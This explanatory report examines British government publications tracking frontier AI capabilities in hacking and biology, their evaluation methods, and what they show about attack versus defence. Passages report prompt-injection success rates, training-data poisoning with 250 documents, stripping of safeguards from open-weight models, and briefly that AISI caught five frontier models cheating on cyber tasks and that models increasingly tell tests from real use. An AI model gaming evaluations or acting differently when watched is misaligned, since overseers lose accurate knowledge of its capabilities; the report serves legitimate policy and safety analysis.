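# Government Trend Reports on Frontier AI Capabilities and the Comparison of Attack with Defence

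## Who publishes the reports and what they measure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some of their abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and guiding a novice through laboratory work. Two publications backed by the British government track how these abilities grow from one generation of models to the next. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report), published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pools the institute's own tests of more than 30 models. The *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research. Its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short supplements, the Key Updates, in between.

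Ministers, security staff and journalists use these reports to judge whether AI is helping attackers faster than it helps defenders. Official statements from late 2026 point both ways. In October, the Cabinet Office reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that two pilots with frontier AI had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. By December, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation. Both statements can be true, and comparing them requires some knowledge of who took the measurements and what they used.

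### A testing body inside government

AISI has tested models since November 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025, when the minister responsible told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's remit, which did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

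AISI has no power to compel anyone. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. AISI does not appear to want to be a regulator. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The lack of power matters little for released models, which AISI can test as any user can, but its access to unreleased models is limited to what developers choose to show it.

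For its first two years, AISI shared most of its results only with government and AI companies. Exceptions included a blog post with headline results on publicly available models, which the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced in May 2024. The Trends Report was the first attempt to show the public a trend, and the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes this change to the pace of development AISI was seeing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says ministers meant to use the findings in policy decisions and in dealings with developers and national security partners.

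### A review of other people's research

The Safety Report grew out of a summit on AI safety that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration and agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. The review was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically assesses climate science for governments. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the review. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, an interim version came out in May 2024, before the first full edition.

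An expert panel advises Bengio. Its members are usually described as nominated by "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that counts both together. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists members from 30 countries, plus the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Nominees tend to be working scientists. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page.

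According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists read early versions of the report. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies therefore comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decide which comments to take up. The writers make no policy recommendations. Since 2026 they have covered only what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and have dropped earlier topics such as bias, privacy and copyright.

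### Who has the final say

AISI and the Safety Report are closely linked. The report's secretariat sits inside AISI "to provide operational support", according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press statement from the report's Office of the Chair. For the 2026 edition, nine members of the secretariat came from AISI and five from Mila, a Quebec institute to which Bengio belongs. The Crown owns the text, and Bengio's public listing of it carries the number DSIT 2026/001, which places it in a UK government research series. In May 2024, Bengio sat on AISI's external advisory board, alongside the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

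Outsiders understandably confuse the two. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, names AISI as the publisher of the 2026 edition. AISI had itself encouraged the confusion two years earlier by listing the interim version among its own "products".

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, gives the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. If panel members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The secretariat has no vote or veto. It handles recruitment, advises the Chair on who should write, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises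 on making the text suitable for a policy audience.

Officials drew up those rules for the first report and asked for a review before any later one. The front matter of the 2026 edition describes the same division of labour. The Chair "has ultimate responsibility", the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writing team under the Chair had full discretion over the content. None of the writers lists AISI as an employer, though one works for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research in Britain. On its page for the first edition, the UK government denied that industry or government had any influence over the content. That is a strong claim, given that government staff coordinate the edits. Based on the documents, a fairer description is that AISI supplies staff work and advice, while Bengio is responsible for all of the content.

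### Pooling tests and reviewing a literature

The two publishers also produce different kinds of knowledge. AISI aggregates its own measurements. It can test a 2023 model and a 2025 model on the same tasks, under conditions it controls, so it can attribute a difference in scores to the models with some confidence. It sometimes gets access to a model before public release, or to a version whose safeguards (the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) differ from those in the public version. An academic reviewer would rarely have either kind of access.

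Outsiders cannot check much of the Trends Report because AISI does not name the models and withholds details of high-risk tasks to avoid helping anyone misuse them. AISI also warns that the report is neither a forecast nor a comprehensive review of the literature. It covers little of what other laboratories have found or what criminals have done recently.

Bengio and colleagues review existing literature, so they can set a laboratory experiment beside a company's account of hackers it caught using its service, and report where researchers disagree. However, they cannot rerun the studies. If two studies used different tasks, models and time limits, reviewers have to compare them as they stand, and the 2024 principles allow for some sources that have not been peer reviewed. Reviewers also cannot cite what nobody has published. According to a passage from the 2026 edition quoted in Security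 Management, data on how states use AI are often classified, and researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues also describe a problem of delay, an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

The methods overlap in one place, because the literature that the Safety Report surveys includes AISI's published results. When the Safety Report cites an AISI test, both reports rely on the same measurement, so their agreement on that point should count as one piece of evidence.

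### The tests

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run in controlled conditions. The simplest kind is a question set. AISI has two in the life sciences, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or comparable experience also answered the questions, averaging 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These averages are the expert baseline, which AISI draws as the zero line on its charts. The charts show how far a model scores above or below the baseline, as a proportion of the experts' score. A model that scores 57% in biology has scored 50% higher than the experts, so it appears at +0.5. Because the baseline is low, large relative gains are easier to reach, and a perfect biology score would appear at about +1.6.

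Capture-the-flag tasks test hacking through practical exercises. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or system, and the model passes if it recovers the string. The weakness might be a faulty cryptographic check or an error in source code. AISI's narrow cyber suite is a collection of self-contained tasks of this kind. AISI grades them by how much experience a person would need to complete them, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner (three to ten years in the profession) to expert (ten years or more). It defines an apprentice as having one to three years of experience in its glossary but less than one year in its list of milestones.

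Each task also has a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI uses these lengths to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a stated probability. In a later post, AISI said that it had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and that the suite covers only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks.

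Cyber ranges partly fill that gap. A range is a simulated computer network in which the model must chain many steps into an attack, so an early failure can block everything after it. A model may do well on every separate skill in the narrow suite and still get stuck halfway through a network. One of AISI's ranges has nine flags along the route, and reaching each one takes a sequence of actions.

In all these tests, a model works alone inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it proceed through many steps. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, a set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Some had frontier models and others had only the internet, and AISI compared the odds that the protocol would be feasible. A rise in the odds can be mistaken for an equal rise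 in the success rate. If one in five people in the internet group succeeds, the odds are 1 to 4. Quadrupling those odds makes them even, which raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, or two and a half times. The uplift studies AISI describes in the Trends Report concern laboratory work. Its cyber scores don't measure what a competent human hacker can achieve with a model's help, which is probably the more common case.

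For its charts, AISI normally gives each model ten tries at each task and records the share that succeed. The error bar extends *s*/√*n* either side of the model's average, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, that is eight percentage points either way. The formula treats the tasks as independent. The error bar covers uncertainty about the model's average on tasks of that kind, but not about whether the tasks resemble a real break-in.

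Most of the charts show a line for the best score so far. If three models come out in turn and score 30%, 25% and 45%, the line starts at 30%, stays there, and then jumps to 45%. It can never fall, and it hides models that score below the earlier best. This is a defensible choice for a question about attackers, since an attacker can pick the best model they can access. AISI dates each point by the model's original release, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later, updated version. Those early points may be too high, which would make progress look slower than it was.

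Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt at the narrow cyber suite to keep results comparable over the years, and it accepts that this limit understates what the newest models can do. Cheating can inflate scores, because a pass gained through a loophole in the test is little evidence of the skill being tested. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that AISI had checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five. Bengio and colleagues see a wider problem, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

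### From a score to an attack

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only what a model could be used to do. For an attack to happen, someone must want to carry it out, and must either get past the model's safeguards or find an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The target must also have a weakness the attacker can exploit, and its defenders must miss it. AISI acknowledges that success in controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world, where delay, cost and the difficulty of fitting a model into a working operation all get in the way. Its May 2024 progress report had already said that many risks come from the setting in which people deploy a model, so testers need to assess society's resilience as well as the model's capabilities.

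Evidence of harm comes from actual incidents, which test scores cannot establish. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Evidence that AI assisted an attack does not show how much it helped or whether the attackers would have got in without it. The Trends Report consists largely of test results. Bengio's report can also include incidents, but many of them come from AI companies' own security analyses, and a company sees best what happens on its own service.

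Defence is even harder than attack to judge from a capability chart. A test of whether a model can find a vulnerability doesn't distinguish between finding a flaw to exploit it and finding it to repair it. The Commons committee observed that AI-powered discovery protects key services only when it is possible to identify the affected systems and deploy fixes to them. A model's score on a hacking task doesn't show how quickly the people who run those systems can do this.

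## The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and its two updates

The first full edition of the Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025, covers both attack and defence. Its 96 contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024. The Safety Report describes the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks as "growing but currently limited" and says it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Later models have far surpassed the ones it discusses, so its figures, and those in the two Key Updates that followed, are best read as a record of 2025.

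### Evidence on cyberattacks

The International AI Safety Report judged that models could manage hacking tasks of low and medium complexity but could not beat human experts. It identified no published system that had broken into a real network on its own. It explained that this is harder than finding a flaw in source code because the attacker starts with little or no knowledge of how the target works, and a single wrong character can make an attempt fail. Its evidence of real misuse came from companies such as Microsoft, which had reported that state-sponsored groups used models to translate technical papers, analyse publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and get help with scripts.

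A chart of three tests supports the claim that models were improving quickly. In OpenAI's internal hacking exercises at high-school level, the success rate rose from 20% to 43%. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, it rose from 10% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. On material from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, it rose from 21% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 79% for the company's o1, released four months later. The chart shows only the best new model in each month.

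Some of these percentages rest on very few tasks. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) has 40, so 10% is four tasks and 17.5% is seven. Without hints, the best of the eight models tested finished only tasks that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. The January report cites this limit next to another evaluation, in which models performed about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. The two numbers do not conflict, since 11 minutes is the time the fastest teams needed and 35 minutes is the time people had available.

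The same pages contain evidence of slower progress and of benefits to defenders. Google had reported that its Gemini 1.5 model improved only on simple offensive tasks, and OpenAI still rated o1 as low-risk for cybersecurity. Google's Big Sleep system found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was then fixed. The report also warned that test scores could be too high or too low. Models may have seen a task or its solution during training, which inflates the score. Scores can also understate the risk, because a near miss counts as a failure even if a person with moderate experience could finish the task.

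### Fourteen planted flaws

The 79% figure comes from results in *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024). The paper tested six models on 14 flaws that the organisers of DARPA's competition had planted in one of its programs, a copy of the web server Nginx. For each flaw, the researchers gave the model the vulnerable code, the code that would run its answer, and the type of error to trigger, and the model had to write an input that caused that error. They had already repaired the other flaws so that these would not distract it. If the model failed, it criticised its own attempt and tried again, up to eight times.

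A preview version of o1 succeeded on 11 of the 14 flaws and GPT-4o on three. The paper gives o1-preview's success rate as 64.71%, which is 11 out of 17. DARPA had numbered the flaws up to 17, but three were missing from the release. The January report evidently uses 14 as the denominator, which is the better choice and gives 79% for o1-preview and 21% for GPT-4o.

The Safety Report's caption, which is less careful than its arithmetic, describes o1 as "autonomously detecting" 79% of vulnerabilities, although the researchers had given the model the files that contained the flaws. An attacker who faces a large, unfamiliar program has to find the right file first. The test therefore measured whether a model could trigger a flaw that somebody else had roughly located, which is a useful but narrower skill. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the study's three authors, also belonged to the Safety Report's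 writing group, so the group had first-hand knowledge of the test's design.

The heading above the chart refers to improvement in general-purpose AI systems as a group, but only one model in this study improved. The other four models came out after GPT-4o, and none solved more than three flaws. A later version of the paper raised o1-preview's score to 92.85% (13 out of 14) and reported that the December 2024 release of o1 did worse than the preview.

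Even so, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o is too large to be an accident of the sample. The gap is 57 percentage points, while AISI's formula for error bars gives about 11 points either way for each model on 14 pass-or-fail tasks. DARPA had published the program only recently, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. o1-preview probably did better because it worked longer on each problem, taking an average of 89 seconds to write an input, compared with 18 seconds for GPT-4o. It also needed far fewer attempts, so its whole test cost $31, compared with $75 for GPT-4o.

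The failures support the warning about near misses. GPT-4o failed on one flaw only because it sent the wrong type of web request. On another, o1-preview identified the vulnerable part of the request but did not use the unusual option that would have triggered the error. A person who knew the software could have corrected either attempt, so the score understates what a skilled hacker could do with these models. It also overstates what the models could do alone, because the researchers helped them.

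### When AI would favour attackers

The January 2025 report calls the balance between attackers and defenders unclear. It says AI would probably tip the balance towards attackers if it automated tasks that an attack requires but not the corresponding defences, or if attackers had access to the most advanced AI while some defenders did not.

Their examples mostly concern the second condition. Small businesses may be unable to afford AI-based security, hospitals run a mixture of old systems on limited budgets, and operators of electricity substations have to follow strict rules before they adopt anything new. Criminals have no such constraints. An example of the first condition is malicious changes hidden in computer hardware, which defenders struggle to predict or detect, although AI could also help chip designers find weaknesses before production.

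AI tools may catch flaws in new code before anyone uses it, but a lot of code already in use has never been checked this way. Repairing it is slow because operators must test each change to avoid disrupting their services. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, some systems stayed exposed for weeks even though a patch was available. The International AI Safety Report predicted a transition period in which attackers with advanced AI could exploit old code faster than defenders could repair it.

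This is the most useful part of the January edition for anyone comparing attack with defence, because the conditions are specific enough to check. Checking them would require data such as how many hospitals use AI-based defences or how long a patch takes to reach those hospitals. The report gives examples instead of measurements, and none of the three tests in its chart could have supplied the missing data.

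### Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

The International AI Safety Report described growing evidence that AI lowered some barriers in biology for both novices and experts, but said the practical effect was unclear. Most of the new evidence on language models came from OpenAI's tests of o1. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy in finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%. However, o1's instructions often left out crucial safety information, such as a warning that an experiment would produce an explosive intermediate. OpenAI raised its own assessment of biological risk from low to medium.

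Studies of earlier models had found no significant improvement over plans people made with the internet alone. The January report also included these results, and stressed that a good plan does not give a novice the materials or practical skill to carry it out. Nobody had yet published a test of how well novices perform laboratory work under a model's instruction.

Other figures concern AI tools for scientists. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how proteins bind to small molecules in 90% of cases, compared with 42% for the previous best method. Another tool, EVEscape, predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Such predictions could help vaccine developers prepare for new variants, but they could also help a weapons designer evade immunity. The evidence on chemical weapons was thinner. The report cited research in which scientists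 used a drug-design tool meant to reduce toxicity to increase it instead.

One figure measures a defence outside the models, the screening that companies selling synthetic DNA use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers found that some screening software missed a large proportion of hazards that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar, and showed that updated software could detect about 97% of them. Few of the other results pair an attack with its defence in this way. The report gave no overall verdict on which side AI would favour in biology.

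### Written answers about a biological attack

The largest jump on the January report's biology chart is on questions about releasing a biological weapon, where GPT-4o answered 15% correctly and o1 answered 80%. The text gives what appears to be the same 80% as the success rate in "simulated" delivery tasks. The report adds that details of these tests were unavailable, so nobody could tell how well they reflected the practical difficulties of delivery.

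Both figures come from OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a summary of safety tests published with the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes what seems to be the same test in more detail. The test consists of long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. A version of o1-preview without its usual safeguards marked the answers, and OpenAI compared its marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement.

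On that description, the 80% measures the quality of written answers, as marked by an AI model. The chart refers to the percentage of questions correct, which fits this design. The word "simulated" suggests that the model acted out a delivery or worked through a realistic setting, but nothing in OpenAI's account supports that. The caveat about missing details was therefore justified, but a reader who saw only the number could have thought it measured something much closer to an attack.

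OpenAI had collected better evidence about how much its earlier model, GPT-4o, helped people. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an uplift study that randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) points out that OpenAI did not assess how useful o1 was to novices. The evidence about novices therefore became weaker just as the scores rose sharply.

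By August 2025, models outside their developers' control also had this ability. OpenAI tested its downloadable gpt-oss models and the Chinese models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1. With refusals removed or bypassed, all of them seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five stages. The comparison was uneven because only the OpenAI models could browse the web.

### Why a yearly report was too slow

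OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, between the January edition's writing deadline and its publication. The model did much better than any earlier one on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning, and on one of them it performed at a level that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed the risks.

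The Key Updates were a response to this problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that the field could change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks. The first update came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

The main development since January was the spread of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had previously improved models mainly by using more data and computing power in the first stage of training. Many of the largest gains of 2025 came from a later stage, when developers used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct solutions. A model trained this way can also use more computing power to answer a question, for example by writing a longer chain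 of steps or by working out several solutions and comparing them.

This made progress harder for outsiders to follow. Developers could improve a model considerably without building a larger one, and its performance came to depend partly on how much computing power its user would pay for. The o1 result on the Nginx flaws was an early example.

The First Key Update reports rapid gains on general benchmarks. The best models correctly answered less than 5% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam in early 2024 and about 26% by August 2025. On a set of real software engineering problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. The length of software and reasoning tasks that models complete half the time grew from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year.

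Scores on realistic work were much lower. The best AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of those in a simulated software company. The best model succeeded 12% of the time in a test of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Bengio and colleagues also cited a study in which reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

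### The figures on cyber and biology

The section on risks in the First Key Update contains few numbers. The figures on cyberattacks come from a forecast by the National Cyber Security Centre and from DARPA's competition. The main figure on biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions by Götting and colleagues. The other biology figures cover automated laboratories, AI research assistants and the number of specialised tools.

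| Claim in the First Key Update | Source | What the source covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly (95–100% confidence) make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027 | National Cyber Security Centre | A forecast, with no model test behind the percentage |
| The time available to fix a disclosed flaw has shrunk to days in some cases | National Cyber Security Centre | An assessment of the threat |
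| AI found 77% of planted flaws and patched 61% across 54 million lines of code | DARPA | One system, by the Update's account |
| Language models troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested | Götting and colleagues | "Current language models", with no number given |
| Remotely operated laboratories cut some experiments from months to hours | RAND, a research organisation | Laboratories, not models |
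| AI "co-scientists" handle some work that took expert teams weeks or months | A news article in *Nature* and a paper on Google's system | Individual systems in use |
| The number of AI-enabled biological tools is growing | Webster and colleagues | A count of many tools |

None of these figures compares successive general-purpose models on the same cyber or biology test. The evidence of a trend comes from general scores for coding, mathematics and reasoning. It is reasonable to infer from these scores that models are also improving at hacking, since a model that writes and debugs code better will probably also be better at exploiting it. However, the First Key Update contains no curve showing how fast cyber capabilities were growing.

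Some of the supporting citations are also weaker than they look. Bengio and colleagues cite six sources for the statement that AI can find and patch software flaws and compete with leading human hacking teams. One is a 2021 survey that predates the current generation of models. Another is AISI's headline results from May 2024, which predate the January edition. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), to which the US government's AI safety institute contributed, is recent and relevant, but it measures how well AI agents can exploit publicly known vulnerabilities in web applications, not how well they can patch them.

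Public tests of this kind soon became outdated. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that when it released Claude Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing had been hard enough to measure what the model could do.

On biology, the First Key Update also describes decisions by three companies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind treated the knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as an early warning sign. These decisions show how uncertain the companies were about their own products, but they are not evidence that any of these models would enable an attack. The update also notes that experts still disagreed about whether AI would substantially help a realistic attacker.

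The update again describes the future balance between attack and defence as "currently unclear", and gives one argument for each side. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, while a defender has to find and patch them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each step gives the defender a chance to detect it. Both arguments were familiar before AI, and neither indicates whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The update omits the January report's two conditions, which did indicate this, and its discussion of hospitals and old software. It does warn that AI coding assistants can introduce security flaws into widely used applications, which would give defenders more to repair.

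Less than two months after the First Key Update, OpenAI gave a stronger warning about cyber capabilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI said its upcoming models were likely to reach its "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The company pointed to models' growing ability to work on their own for longer periods.

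### Safeguards and company promises

*International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy for reducing these risks with several layers, each of which may stop a harm that the others miss. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it after release. The last layer is society's ability to resist harm, recover from it or adapt to it. The update includes this layer in its diagram "for comprehensiveness" and leaves its discussion to the 2026 edition.

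Their best-known figure is the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. The rate had been falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The data came from AI developers and covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if nobody stops the attacker from trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate over ten attempts would mean a chance of about 7% on each one, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because attackers learn from failure and some defences hold against a whole class of attacks, so real attempts are not independent. In December 2025, AISI instead measured safeguards by the expert time needed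 to break them, and found a 40-fold increase in one comparison.

Two other figures suggest that tampering with a model can take little data. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model of any size behave badly in response to particular prompts. Some developers remove harmful knowledge from open-weight models to make them safer, but others can reverse this with further training on fewer than 100 examples. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the cost of getting around safeguards might be falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them.

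Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards can keep a capability from attackers. The Second Key Update estimated that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Even if a company protects its newest model well, an attacker may be able to download a similar one within a year and remove its protections. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but the update has no data on whether they do.

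The main figure on risk management is the number of AI companies with a published or announced plan for testing and controlling their most capable models, which more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12. These plans usually set capability levels at which a company promises stronger security or restrictions on access. Many of the promises are voluntary, and companies had an uneven record of keeping earlier ones. One study found that they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights against theft. The count therefore doesn't measure whether the promises reduce harm, which is harder to establish.

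Nearly all these figures describe restraints on models or on the companies that make them. They do not measure how well a hospital could withstand an attack, how quickly a water company installs patches, or whether a laboratory would notice an unusual outbreak. Tools for tracing AI-generated content come closest to a defence the public can use, but the International AI Safety Report says that fairly simple editing can remove or forge the traces.

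The Second Key Update uses "attack-defence landscape" to describe the contest between people who try to break a model's safeguards and developers who try to strengthen them, whereas in the earlier documents the two sides are hackers and the organisations they target. Stronger safeguards may help those organisations, but they can also get in the way. The report series notes that strong coding skills are valuable for legitimate work and open to misuse in cyberattacks, so a developer who limits them may also deprive defenders of a useful tool.

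The February 2026 edition concluded that technical safeguards will have to work together with measures such as better detection tools and stronger institutions, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Bengio and colleagues still saw fundamental limitations in the safeguards themselves, despite the progress since January 2025.

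## Cyberattack skills in AISI's Trends Report of December 2025

The First Key Update had no curve for hacking ability. Two months later, AISI published one in the Trends Report, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its four charts on cyber skills show how often models succeed at tasks of different difficulty, how long a task they can complete, how much a better scaffold helps, and how far they get through a simulated network.

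The AI Security Institute itself states many of the limits on these results, but usually some pages away from the headlines they apply to. The table shows the headlines and their limits side by side.

| Headline claim | What AISI measured | Limit AISI states elsewhere in the Trends Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time | Average success over ten tries at each task | Success in controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world |
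| A model completed expert-level tasks for the first time | At least one success on at least one task | Readers should not over-interpret small differences |
| Performance in some areas doubles every eight months | Length of the cyber tasks that models complete half the time | The findings are not a forecast |
| Models still struggle with realistic, multi-stage attacks | Success on three of nine flags, each scored separately | Tests may understate the most that models can do |

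### Success rates by difficulty

The best models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in the third quarter of 2025. Labels in the PDF version of the Trends Report, which are missing from the web version, show that much of the rise came late. According to AISI, models first averaged above 20% on these tasks in the last quarter of 2024, two years after they passed that mark on technical non-expert tasks. AISI's summary gives a slightly different starting point for apprentice-level tasks, just over 10% in early 2024, but this hardly changes the trend.

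The rise is also too large to be due to chance in which tasks AISI chose. AISI did not publish the number of tasks at each level in December 2025, but its July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes a set of 70 tasks it keeps for comparisons over time, 25 of them at apprentice level. With 25 tasks and an average of 50%, the standard error would be at most about ten percentage points, and the models gained more than 40 points.

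The apprentice level is AISI's judgement of how difficult a task is. AISI gives no score for human apprentices on the same tasks, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model is half as good as an apprentice. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) explained how the British institute made these judgements. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed a difficulty rating for each skill it required, and an in-house researcher then checked the ratings for consistency. For 15 tasks from a public competition, the reviewers also knew how human competitors had done. Forging a certificate so that a local server appeared to be a safe website was rated as non-expert work, while breaking out of a restricted part of a file system was rated as requiring apprentice-level skill at exploiting vulnerabilities.

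The joint report also warned that the tasks might not reflect the real work of people at each level. The data therefore do not fully support the chart title in the PDF, which says that models perform cyber tasks "as well as technical non-experts". For cyber tasks, AISI compared models with a scale its reviewers had built, whereas in biology and chemistry it compared them with the scores of actual scientists.

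AISI's two definitions of apprentice level add to the difficulty. Its list of milestones defines the level as under one year of experience, but AISI used one to three years in December 2024 and again in July 2026, so the shorter range is probably a mistake. This matters somewhat because progress from under one year of experience to more than ten sounds more dramatic than progress from three.

The suite also leaves out parts of a real attack. At the end of 2024, none of its 47 tasks tested social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving access, and only two involved writing or using malicious code. AISI has since enlarged the suite, and the Trends Report mentions malware development as one of the skills tested. The report gives no breakdown by skill, so a rise in the average could come mostly from one kind of task, such as finding flaws in source code.

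### The first expert-level task

In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. A label on AISI's chart refers to a single task, but the list of milestones refers to "tasks". The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the task as "requiring up to 10 years of experience", whereas AISI gives 10 years as the minimum.

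AISI does not report how many expert tasks the model attempted, how many it completed, or how often it succeeded in ten tries. The set that AISI described in July 2026 contains eight expert tasks. It can serve as the basis for a worked example, although AISI has not confirmed that it used the same eight in 2025.

Suppose that a model solves one of the eight tasks on every try and never solves the other seven. Its success rates are one 1 and seven 0s, so its mean is 1/8, or 12.5%. The standard deviation of the eight rates is 0.354. AISI's formula then gives

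*s*/√*n* = 0.354/√8 = 0.125,

which is a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The error bar runs from zero to 25%. (This uses the usual standard deviation for a sample, which divides by *n* − 1. Dividing by *n* would give 11.7 points.)

The mean and the standard error are equal here, as they are whenever a model succeeds on only one task. If there are *n* tasks and the model solves that one in a proportion *p* of its tries, both equal *p*/*n*. A model that solved one of the eight tasks in a single try out of ten would score 1.25%, with a standard error of 1.25 points. The 2024 suite had only two expert tasks, so a model that solved one on every try and never solved the other would have scored 50%, with a standard error of 50 points. Running each task a hundred times instead of ten would not remove this uncertainty, which comes from the small number of tasks.

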